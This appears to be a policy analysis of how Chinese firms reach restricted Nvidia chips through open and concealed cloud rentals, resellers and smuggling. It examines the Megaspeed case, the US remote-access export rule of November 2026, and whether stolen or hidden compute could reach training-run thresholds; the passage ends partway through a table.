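Many of Nvidia's AI chips go first to companies that build servers, such as Dell, Supermicro and Aivres. These companies sell the servers to cloud operators, which put them in their own buildings or in space leased from data-centre owners. The operators then rent the chips to tenants, or to resellers who find the tenants.

A large AI developer usually leases a whole cluster, often for years. For example, the Chinese internet company Tencent reportedly signed contracts worth over $1.2 billion for chips run by Datasection, a Japanese neocloud (Fudzilla, *Chinese AI Giants skirt export ban with GPU rentals*, 2025, summarising a Financial Times report). An operator will normally know the name of a tenant that large, and so will its lenders, because the rent repays the loan. When the United States tightened its rules in November 2026, banks reportedly put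 loans on hold for projects with Chinese tenants (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, 2026), so they evidently knew who some of the tenants were.

A small customer may rent eight chips for an afternoon through a marketplace, a website that lists spare capacity from many owners. The marketplace has the customer's email address and payment card, but the owner of the chips may see only that the marketplace has sent a job.

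Each company generally knows only the parties it deals with directly. A data-centre owner can see how much electricity the servers draw but has little reason to ask who logs in. A chip maker that wants to know about the tenant has to ask its customer, who may have to ask someone else.

Chip sellers have recently begun to ask who the final users are. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia set its overseas cloud partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese business. Later in November, companies selling Nvidia chips told neoclouds that they would not supply them if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Both policies depend on the operator knowing its tenants and reporting them truthfully. If a Chinese company rents through a front company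 in Singapore, the operator may count it towards the non-Chinese 51%.

### Renting under one's own name

Reports about Chinese access to American chips often treat two practices as one. In open rental, a Chinese company signs a contract in its own name for chips in another country. In concealed rental, an intermediary hides the company from the provider. Open rental may worry the US government just as much, but the provider knows who the tenant is, and the dispute is about whether the law should allow the deal.

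The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS understood an export as sending hardware or code out of the country, or making software available for download abroad. Logging in to a remote machine therefore did not count if the user could not download its software. The licence requirement in the November 2026 rule narrowed this exception.

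Until then, the law dealt mainly with who owned the chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) explains that a company could generally rent restricted chips to Chinese customers as long as neither it nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. The government had incomplete information about these lawful rentals. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026, nearly four years after the first broad controls on advanced chips, BIS was still mapping how Chinese AI firms rented Nvidia chips overseas.

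A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, traced one such rental. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, which builds servers. The servers went to Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, which ran them in Jakarta and rented them to INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up developing AI for finance and health. The 32 racks held 2,304 chips, 72 in each, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which American companies could not sell to China. Lawyers called the arrangement completely legal.

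PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* relays the companies' answers, which give some idea of who checked whom. Nvidia said that its compliance team evaluates partners before they receive its products, which describes a check on the companies it supplies but not necessarily on their tenants. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said that customers from outside Indonesia all go through the same regulation. INF Tech said that it complied with US export controls and did no research with military applications. Aivres did not respond.

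Stricter identity checks would have made no difference here, because Indosat already knew the user was INF Tech. Indosat would have found it much harder to confirm that the company did no military work, since that depends on what the chips were computing.

### A university and its reseller

Customers can reach a large American cloud through resellers. In August 2024, Reuters reported on more than 50 tender documents, in which Chinese state bodies publicly announce their purchases. According to DatacenterDynamics' *State-linked Chinese entities use AWS for access to high-end chips*, 11 Chinese organisations in the documents sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Four named AWS as the provider and, according to Verdict, reached it through Chinese intermediaries.

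Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS account with access to A100 and H100 chips, which it bought through a company called Yunda Technology, according to a Reuters report that VOA published. The tender did not specify the project, and neither the university nor Yunda responded to Reuters. A vocational college in Fujian province spent less, 85,000 yuan, according to ThePrint's list of purchases.

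These are small amounts of compute. At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023, $28,000 would rent eight chips for about a month. A customer check that starts at hundreds or thousands of chips would not cover the university.

It isn't clear whether AWS knew who the user was, because the account may have been in the university's name or in Yunda's. OODA Loop quotes Amazon as saying that AWS "complies with all applicable U.S. laws", and the purchases did not break American rules. If Yunda held the account, anyone who searched the Chinese tender notices could have learned more about the user than AWS could from its own customer file. A private company that bought through Yunda would not have published a tender.

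### Megaspeed

The largest known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, according to reporting that Grunewald cites. Its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from nothing to $294 million, according to business filings cited in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026).

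The filings don't reliably show who ran Megaspeed. Another Singapore company, Swiftdata, owns all of Megaspeed, and the only listed officers of both are the same two Singapore citizens. The press reported that Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, left her job as Megaspeed's managing director in November 2023. But she was its chief executive when American and Singaporean officials interviewed her in June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Megaspeed says she left in August 2025.

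Singapore's government has since described her as a former chief executive and chairwoman and one of the people who controlled the company, but a supplier that relied on the list of officers would have missed her. The police warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. They found insufficient evidence that she had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases.

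Control matters because the legality of the rentals depended on who owned the chips. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral. A lender that rents the chips and can seize the business if the borrower defaults may have much of an owner's influence without being the legal owner. When New York Times reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and heard that most of the directors were in China. Grunewald calls the company "nominally Singaporean". If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was a company headquartered in China, the sales to Megaspeed would have needed licences.

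The other dispute is over where the chips went. In late 2025, Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips, roughly 50,000 fewer than the company had imported. Nvidia told officials that two of the eight data-centre operators it had visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all the chips, but did not say how many were there. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation), says Nvidia "counted every one". Megaspeed denies smuggling.

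The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its sales records, and the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. In November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not find that any had occurred. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful. On 12 November, it said it was investigating its own export practices, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal*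 (2026).

Megaspeed knew that Alibaba was its tenant, so that part of the business was open rental. Checking Alibaba's identity would not have shown who controlled Megaspeed or where the 50,000 chips were. Nvidia and the other suppliers had to check Megaspeed itself before they shipped anything.

Chinese owners can also buy chips through companies registered in the United States. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified at least two such buyers. This can be legal. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

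None of these cases is a proven example of a reseller hiding a large tenant from a cloud provider. Concealed rental may have been uncommon under the old rules, because most Chinese tenants had little reason to hide. It is also the kind journalists are least likely to find. A Chinese company that could once rent openly now has more reason to use a front, because operators may need a licence to serve it and some suppliers refuse to sell to operators that serve such companies.

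### How much capacity is involved?

Researchers measure this capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match its speed. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts sales of American AI chips from 2022 to 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million. Subtracting compute reserved for the leading American AI developers leaves about 9 million that anyone could rent.

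Estimates of what Chinese companies actually use are less direct. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts chips inside China, whether imported legally, smuggled or made there, plus those that Chinese users can reach abroad, and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute, which would be about 1.3 million of ChinaTalk's total. Subtracting Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 for smuggling leaves roughly 600,000 to 700,000 for rental abroad. The three sets of figures may not refer to the same date, so this result is only a guide to the order of magnitude.

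Smuggling has received more careful study. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the total smuggled in two ways. The first started with the chips that indictments and news reports alleged to have gone missing or been diverted, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure because some allegations might be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators and journalists had noticed about a quarter of the trade, which gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the probable number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each might sell, which gave about 700,000.

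The two results are fairly close, but both rely heavily on journalists' reports. Megaspeed's missing chips account for about 111,000 of the 282,000 on the first list. If Nvidia really has found them all, that list is much too long, although Epoch AI's model allowed for the possibility that none of them reached China. The assumed detection rate affects the results even more, and nobody knows what it should be.

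Nanos and colleagues, who work with the research firm SemiAnalysis, give a larger figure. They say that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Some of their evidence is private, but the part they published in December 2026 comes from trade statistics. Taiwan, where manufacturers make many of the servers, records the country it ships each one to, while China records the country where each was made. A server that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and on to China therefore appears as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and as an import from Taiwan in China's. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending to China.

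Ordinary servers fall under the same customs code, so the gap alone does not prove smuggling. Nanos and colleagues therefore looked at prices. The servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs and about the price of one full of AI chips. They estimate the value of this trade at no less than about $11 billion in 2026. At $400,000 per server and eight chips in each, that would be about 220,000 chips.

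Some of those chips may have been legal. The US government has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China since December 2025, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had arrived by November 2026. At about $34,000 each, the average price Megaspeed paid, those chips would be worth about $1.4 billion. The price evidence is fairly strong, and licensed sales seem too small to explain it. The inference from that evidence to 1.5 gigawatts is harder for an outsider to check, and SemiAnalysis sells the detailed data.

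Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts the 1.5 gigawatts to "up to 1.5 million" chips, which assumes one kilowatt per chip. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips draws about 120 kilowatts, or nearly 1.7 kilowatts per chip, so around 900,000 would be more realistic if most of the chips were recent.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Figure | 90% range |
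|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, as Epoch AI reports | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| Zakaria of ChinaTalk, as Epoch AI reports | Chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Chips smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Nanos and colleagues | Restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China | Over 1.5 gigawatts | Not given |
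| Nanos and colleagues | Server trade visible in public statistics, 2026 | At least about $11 billion | Not given |

None of the estimates in the table includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Chips without a provider

A smuggled chip has no cloud provider that American regulators could order to identify its user. The buyer may install the chip in its own building and use it without opening an account anywhere. The last American record is usually of a sale to a company in a third country, and it will be wrong if that company lied about its plans. Dealers in China have little reason to hide, since Chinese law does not forbid them to sell the chips.

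The new owner may also rent the chips out. Bloomberg found Chinese financing filings that, according to Grunewald's summary, show Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers belonged to a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are right, the distributor knows who is renting its servers but has no duty to tell an American regulator.

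The useful checks therefore come earlier, when someone orders the servers. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro over an alleged scheme to send servers to China through another company. The intermediary was reportedly OBON, a Bangkok firm that received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. Running them would have taken more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand had only a few hundred. A seller who asked which building the servers were going into, and then visited it, would have had a good chance of noticing that something was wrong. Grunewald finds that in most of the alleged cases, a little-known company orders far more chips than its business seems to need and still gets them.

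This complicates the case for banning open rental. A ban keeps Chinese developers from chips they would otherwise use, and smuggling may not fully replace that capacity, because smuggled servers are scarce and expensive. Downing reported black-market prices of up to $2.8 million for racks of Nvidia's B300 chips in November. But some of the demand will probably move to smugglers or to concealed rental. Indosat knows INF Tech's name, can count its chip-hours and can cut it off while it rents openly in Jakarta, but would have no account to close if INF Tech bought smuggled servers instead.

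## Does the US rule of November 2026 reach the final user?

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, restricts the large open rentals that had been legal until then. It applies beyond the account holder, to a restricted company that uses chips through somebody else's account and to chips that somebody else rents on its behalf. But a duty to get a licence begins only when a party that supplies or runs the chips knows what is happening, so a final user who hides well enough may leave nobody with a duty to apply.

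### What needs a licence

Under this rule, a company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under an arms embargo. The list has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

The rule's licence duty attaches to the chips, although *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of that research firm's work by the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. A company needs a licence to export an advanced chip, reexport it (send it from one foreign country to another) or transfer it within a foreign country if the company knows that the chip is for a data centre that will give a restricted company "direct or indirect access" to a significant volume of compute. *BIS Issues Interim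 Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* points out that this partly preserves BIS's old view that remote use is not in itself an export.

The rule can cover rented chips because US export law counts a change in an item's use as a transfer, even if the item doesn't move. Suppose a Malaysian data centre buys chips to serve local banks and later rents them to an AI company in Beijing. The owner, the operator or any "other party making the transfer" then needs a licence for the change. According to Morrison Foerster, this holds even if the party that has the chips took no part in the original purchase. The rule also covers chips built into a foreign-made server. US export rules often ignore American parts that make up a small share of a foreign product, but this rule does not.

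The rule does not seem to cover data centres inside the United States. BIS writes that the control applies to data centres "wherever located", but selling a chip to a data centre in Texas is not an export, and BIS also refers to "overseas data centers". That would explain why Nanos and colleagues still counted American data centres as open to Chinese companies in December, after the rule took effect. A front company in Delaware could probably rent chips in Virginia for a Shanghai developer without anyone needing a licence under this rule.

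### Converting the threshold

Compute is "significant" above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Total processing performance, or TPP, is the US measure of a chip's power: trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Developers commonly train models with 16-bit numbers, so dividing by 16 gives the speed in familiar terms:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17.

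An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold. A B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, performs about 2,250 trillion, so about 330 B200s reach it.

Renting 760 H100s, roughly the threshold, would cost about $2.7 million a month at Heim and Egan's price of $5 per chip-hour. A customer that large normally negotiates with the operator, so the operator has probably met someone from any single tenant above the threshold. The chips that INF Tech rented in Jakarta come to about seven times the threshold if each performs like a B200. Shenzhen University's budget would have covered about eight H100s for a month, or about 1% of the threshold.

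The threshold limits how much computing power a company can use at one time, but not for how long. A tenant with 700 H100s stays below the threshold whether it uses them for a day or a year.

BIS counts "linked data centers" together, so an operator cannot always avoid the threshold by dividing a tenant's chips between two buildings. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a tenant rents 500 H100s from each of three unrelated operators, however, each operator seems to be below the threshold unless their facilities are linked.

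It also matters whether BIS counts tenants together or separately. In its introduction, BIS refers in one place to compute for "an entity" and in another to compute for "companies". Suppose a data centre rents 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese start-ups. It is over the threshold if BIS adds the ten together and far below it if BIS counts each tenant separately. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of aggregation as key issues for companies to raise in public comments. It also suggests that operators consider separating the compute that serves restricted companies from the rest. That would make the restricted share easier to count, but operators might also use it to keep two facilities from counting as linked.

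### Headquarters, parents and control

BIS has used the headquarters test since November 2023 to decide who may receive advanced chips. BIS's regulations give the example of a cloud provider with its headquarters in China and its data centre elsewhere. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration, and some companies were unsure whether the 2023 requirement had lapsed as well. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that the requirement was still in force. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that it covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies even when they operate outside China. The November rule formally scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule and applied the headquarters test to tenants.

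The test deals with the simplest kind of front, a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. If a Chinese developer owns a company in Singapore, the company's ultimate parent is in China and the Singapore address makes no difference.

The rule is harder to apply to a front company with no parent on paper. Suppose a Singaporean citizen owns a company that is headquartered in Singapore, has no corporate parent, and rents chips on the instructions of a Shanghai developer. The rule should still apply, because it covers compute that goes "to or for" a restricted company, and the Singapore company is renting the chips for the Shanghai developer. If a Chinese investor quietly controls the Singapore company but the company uses the chips for its own business, that wording may not cover the case. A lawyer would then have to argue that the company's real headquarters, or its real parent, is in China.

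BIS says that data centres and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including on "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in restricted countries. This requirement is wider than the test for a licence. An operator may find that a Chinese shareholder owns 30% of a tenant and still have to decide whether the tenant is a restricted company. The wider inquiry is still sensible, because the dispute over Megaspeed concerned a lender and an executive whom the company register did not list.

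### What counts as knowing

The export regulations define "knowledge" much as the 2024 proposal did, to include awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance of the facts. A seller's knowledge is assessed at the time of the transaction. If Nvidia sells chips to an operator with no sign of Chinese tenants, and the operator signs a Chinese tenant six months later, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a licence for the change.

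The standard works well when somebody already has the information. An operator that has negotiated a two-year lease with a Chinese internet company cannot plausibly deny knowing who its tenant is. It should also cover a seller that ignores obvious warning signs, such as the outsized orders in the alleged smuggling cases.

The rule works less well when an operator has only a mild suspicion. Suppose a reseller rents 1,000 chips. If the operator asks for a list of the reseller's customers and finds a Beijing laboratory on it, the operator has to apply for a licence or give up the business. If it accepts the reseller's general assurance that everything is legal, it keeps collecting the rent and may never learn anything that would oblige it to do either.

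BIS can answer that it requires due diligence, so a failure to ask may be evidence of deliberate avoidance. That is a good answer when it is clear what a careful operator would have asked. Otherwise, the operator can do the minimum, and officials would have to show that it suspected more than it admits. The more precisely BIS specifies the questions and documents it expects, the less an operator gains by not asking.

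### Four ways to use the same chips

One customer account at a data centre in Japan might control 1,000 H100s, which is above the threshold. Japan is not among the countries for which the new rule requires a licence regardless of the tenant. The operator's obligations depend on who is using the account and what the operator knows.

| Step | Open tenant | Tenant behind a shell company | Reseller's customer | Thief with stolen credentials |
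|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a restricted company using the chips? | Yes, and it signed the contract | Yes, but the shell company signed | Yes, but the reseller signed | Only if the thief works for one |
| Does the wording fit? | Yes: direct access | Yes: compute "for" a restricted company | Yes: indirect access | Doubtful |
| Who knows at the start? | The operator | The people behind the shell | The reseller | The thief |
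| When does the operator need a licence? | From the start | Once it has knowledge | Once it has knowledge | Possibly if it finds out and lets the use continue |

If a restricted company rents openly, an operator that was already serving it above the threshold before 19 November must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". For a new tenant, the operator needs the licence first. BIS will review applications case by case, so refusal is not automatic.

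An open tenant may also fall under the exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS considers these a smaller threat to national security. But a company such as Alibaba, which runs online shops and trains large language models, could use the same chips for both. An operator that does not look at its tenant's code would have to trust what the tenant says it uses the chips for.

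If the customer is a shell company, the operator may complete every required sign-up check and find a genuine director, a genuine bank account and an owner in Singapore. Later signs, such as a loan from a Chinese developer or many logins from Shanghai, might be more useful. If they make Chinese use highly probable, the operator has knowledge of it and must apply for a licence or end the service.

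The reseller is best placed to comply because it knows its own customer. But it may have only an account, and it is debatable whether someone who never possesses a chip can be the "other party making the transfer". If a court decided that such a reseller could not be, the operator would have the duty even though the reseller is the one that knows the customer. BIS could fix this mismatch by stating that reselling access counts as a transfer.

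The rule is hard to apply to a thief, because an operator can hardly be said to "provide" access that somebody steals, and an ordinary criminal has no headquarters. If the thief works for a Chinese AI company, the company gets the compute, but the operator has no knowledge until it notices the intrusion. An operator that then let the use continue would be in a much weaker legal position. Operators would normally expel the thief anyway, so the rule adds little beyond another reason to do so quickly.

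### Licences that do not depend on knowledge

The second main part of the rule is cruder and may catch more. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS chose these countries because it thinks they pose "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

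This requirement lets officials ask about the building, the power supply and the tenants before the chips leave. It applies regardless of what the seller knows, so it would have covered the servers that went to Indosat in Jakarta even if Indosat had concealed INF Tech's name. An applicant can still lie about its tenants, and a truthful one may find new tenants later, but the government has a statement on file that it can check.

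Companies headquartered in the United States do not need this country licence. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the exemption depends on monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Singapore with chips without a licence. The exemption is reasonable if American companies know their customers better than small neoclouds do, but Chinese tender documents show how easily a customer can reach an American cloud through a reseller. If a front company rents chips in that data centre, the government again relies on what the operator knows about its customer.

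Business may also move to countries that are not on the list. BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and threatens them with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export-control system. BIS may put the companies involved on the Entity List. These threats might persuade a government to inspect its own data centres, which American officials usually cannot do without that government's help.

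### Other controls on users and owners

In January 2026, ten months before it restricted rentals abroad, BIS (2026) made it easier to sell some advanced chips to buyers in China itself. It began deciding licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. It applies only to exports from the United States, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

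The conditions include customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access, and lists of remote users. They target the final user more directly than the November rule does, because they require names. But the checks happen inside China, where American officials have little chance of finding out whether a list is complete.

A Shanghai company may get permission to buy H200s and install them in China, while a Malaysian operator needs permission to rent it 800 of the same chips. This combination is odd because the operator can end the rental, which seems to make it easier to control than a sale. BIS decides both kinds of application case by case, so it could favour rental, but the rules don't require it to.

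Ownership also matters under the affiliates rule, which BIS issued in September 2025. The rule extended the restrictions on companies on the Entity List, and on certain other lists, to businesses at least half owned by those companies. Without it, a listed company's subsidiary in another country can often keep buying until BIS lists the subsidiary by name. BIS (2025) suspended the rule for a year, until 9 November 2026. If the rule is back in force, suppliers have to trace the shareholders of every large customer. If BIS has extended the suspension, a listed developer can use an unlisted subsidiary more easily, though the remote access rule would still cover a large rental abroad if the subsidiary's parent is Chinese.

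Congress may give BIS a firmer legal basis. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would add remote access to the export-control law, so that BIS could regulate the service as well as the chips. Nanos and colleagues listed the bill in December among the legislation still to come. It might allow BIS to deal with Chinese companies that use data centres in the United States, which the November rule seems not to cover, but a provider would still have to find out who its user was.

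### The first weeks

Chip sellers reacted before BIS could enforce the rule. On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia (cited in The Straits Times, *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore*, 2026). Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that Nvidia would not allow delivery of their orders. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Nanos and colleagues write that some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips.

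SemiAnalysis estimates that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule, AIAIAI.FYI reports. That figure includes delayed projects that may go ahead once the operator has a licence. The government also intended some of the loss, since it wanted to stop large rentals to Chinese companies. The halt in shipments is harder to defend on those grounds, because it also affects operators with no Chinese tenants.

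Part of the trouble is uncertainty about what operators must do. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026), which summarises the Financial Times report, says that cloud providers in the region have 90 days to prove that their final users are not restricted companies. BIS's own text sets that deadline for data centres that already serve such companies and want to continue. An operator with no such tenants must check its customers, but does not have to prove by February that none are restricted. One executive told the Financial Times that there was no guidance on how to apply for a licence. Qualifying shipments already on their way can be completed by 21 December.

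#### Retroactivity

Operators with Chinese tenants have a reasonable complaint about the timing. They signed their contracts when BIS's published opinions said that cloud access was not an export. Under the May guidance, genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop what they were doing if they otherwise followed the export rules. Six months later, BIS gave those with large Chinese tenants 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster also says that BIS makes "contestable" assertions about whether earlier deployments with Chinese remote users were legal.

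BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", because Chinese companies already needed a licence to acquire the chips. That is a fair argument for restricting future rentals, but it is not a reason to think operators should have expected the change, and it would be a poor basis for punishing anyone who relied on the old opinions.

The penalty for missing the February deadline is "future export restrictions", which a company that needs new American chips every few years has good reason to avoid. That makes it more practical than a fine, which may have no effect on a Malaysian company with no assets in the United States. A front company set up for a single project would have much less reason to avoid the restrictions.

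BIS also skipped the usual first round of public comment. Johnson reports that the department relied on a 2018 export-control law to issue the 132-page rule without notice. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment, which leaves BIS about four weeks to correct any mistakes before the deadline for existing services. Advance notice would have allowed better drafting, but it would also have given Chinese companies months to rent more chips or move to new front companies before the rule took effect.

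#### Enforcement capacity

*Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), from the little-known site Bureaucracy Times, raises a serious concern about enforcement. BIS, which was still mapping Chinese rentals abroad in August, now has to decide on licences for five more countries, read the reports on exempt American companies, and find tenants that operators have missed. BIS also did not write the rule it has to enforce. It says the Treasury and the National Security Council did, which a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan was unprecedented in their experience.

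The best reply is that BIS does not have to watch every data centre if it can frighten a few large suppliers. Nvidia halted shipments to four countries within a week of the rule taking effect, and banks have their own reasons to ask about tenants before lending. This kind of enforcement is fast but imprecise. It is also much weaker for chips already installed, because the seller has been paid and the operator may not need another delivery for years.

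Chinese developers may adapt without hiding their identity. SemiAnalysis expects that they may train their models in China and use overseas data centres for inference. The rule covers both training and inference, but inference is easier to divide. So a developer could rent 300 H100s under its own name in each of several unconnected data centres and stay below the threshold in every one.

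## Could stolen, split or re-rented compute reach a training-run threshold?

A hijacked account or a hidden tenancy lets somebody use compute that the provider's records attribute to someone else. For a law with a training-run threshold, this matters only if they can get enough of it. The amount depends on four numbers:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

A chip spends part of its time waiting for data, and utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that it actually achieves. An H100 has a peak speed of 0.99 × 10^15 operations per second. At the 40% utilisation that Heim and Egan assumed, it performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours.

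Meta's Llama 3.1-405B provides a rough check on the formula. Meta trained the model on 16,384 H100s using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take 68 days by the formula at 40% utilisation. That result is plausible, since *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites Meta's record of hardware failures over 54 days of the training.

Renting an H100 has become cheaper since 2023, when Heim and Egan assumed $5 an hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that the mid-October price was $2.74 in an index of neocloud transactions, while the median in 36 advertisements was $3.53.

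| Size of run | H100 chip-hours at 40% utilisation | Cost at $2.74 an hour | Cost at $3.53 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 70,000 | $190,000 | $250,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | $19 million | $25 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | $190 million | $250 million |

The smallest of these runs matters because Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set a lower reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

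The costs are approximate. H100 prices rose again in late November, when a B200 cost $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so at that price the same work would cost more on a B200. Training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones would lower the cost, because an H100 processes them twice as fast, and a developer who can do so needs as few as half the chip-hours. None of these adjustments changes a result by a factor of ten, and the differences between the routes are mostly larger than that.

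### What a thief could afford

Brucato's estimate of a $46,000-a-day theft is a useful benchmark because real losses have been roughly that size. If the thief could spend the money on H100s at $2.50 an hour, it would pay for 18,400 chip-hours a day, or about 770 chips running day and night. Those chips would perform 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP a day. The thief would reach 10^23 FLOP in four days, but would need over a year to reach 10^25 and more than ten years to reach 10^26.

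Even this overstates the threat, because the $46,000 was the list price of a model's answers, and a thief cannot convert access to those answers into training time. A thief with wider permissions would still need a quota for hundreds of linked AI chips.

The thief would also have to go unnoticed for long enough. At $46,000 a day for three weeks, as long as METR's intruder lasted, the theft would yield about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The largest bill in Google's cases, about $1 million, would buy a similar amount of compute. To reach the threshold, a thief would need about 18 victims who each lost that much, and would have to make all their chips work together.

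A theft of ordinary size could, however, reach the old biological threshold of 10^23 FLOP within a week if the thief had access to the chips themselves rather than only to a model's outputs. The victim might not have seen the bill by then.

An AI company's own clusters would also be an exception. An intruder or dishonest employee who could divert 10,000 H100s for a month unnoticed would have enough compute for 10^25 FLOP. That many chips would have been about 0.6% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. None of the thefts that victims and security companies have described comes close to this scale, and a company short of chips would probably notice that 10,000 were missing.

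### What a tenant could rent

A hidden tenant has fewer problems, because it pays for the chips and the operator wants the business. The table compares two re-rented clusters with the theft, and includes the chips that INF Tech rented openly in Jakarta as an example of a real contract. All figures assume 40% utilisation and 16-bit numbers.

| Route | H100s or equivalent | FLOP per day | Time to 10^23 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
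|---|---|---|---|---|---|
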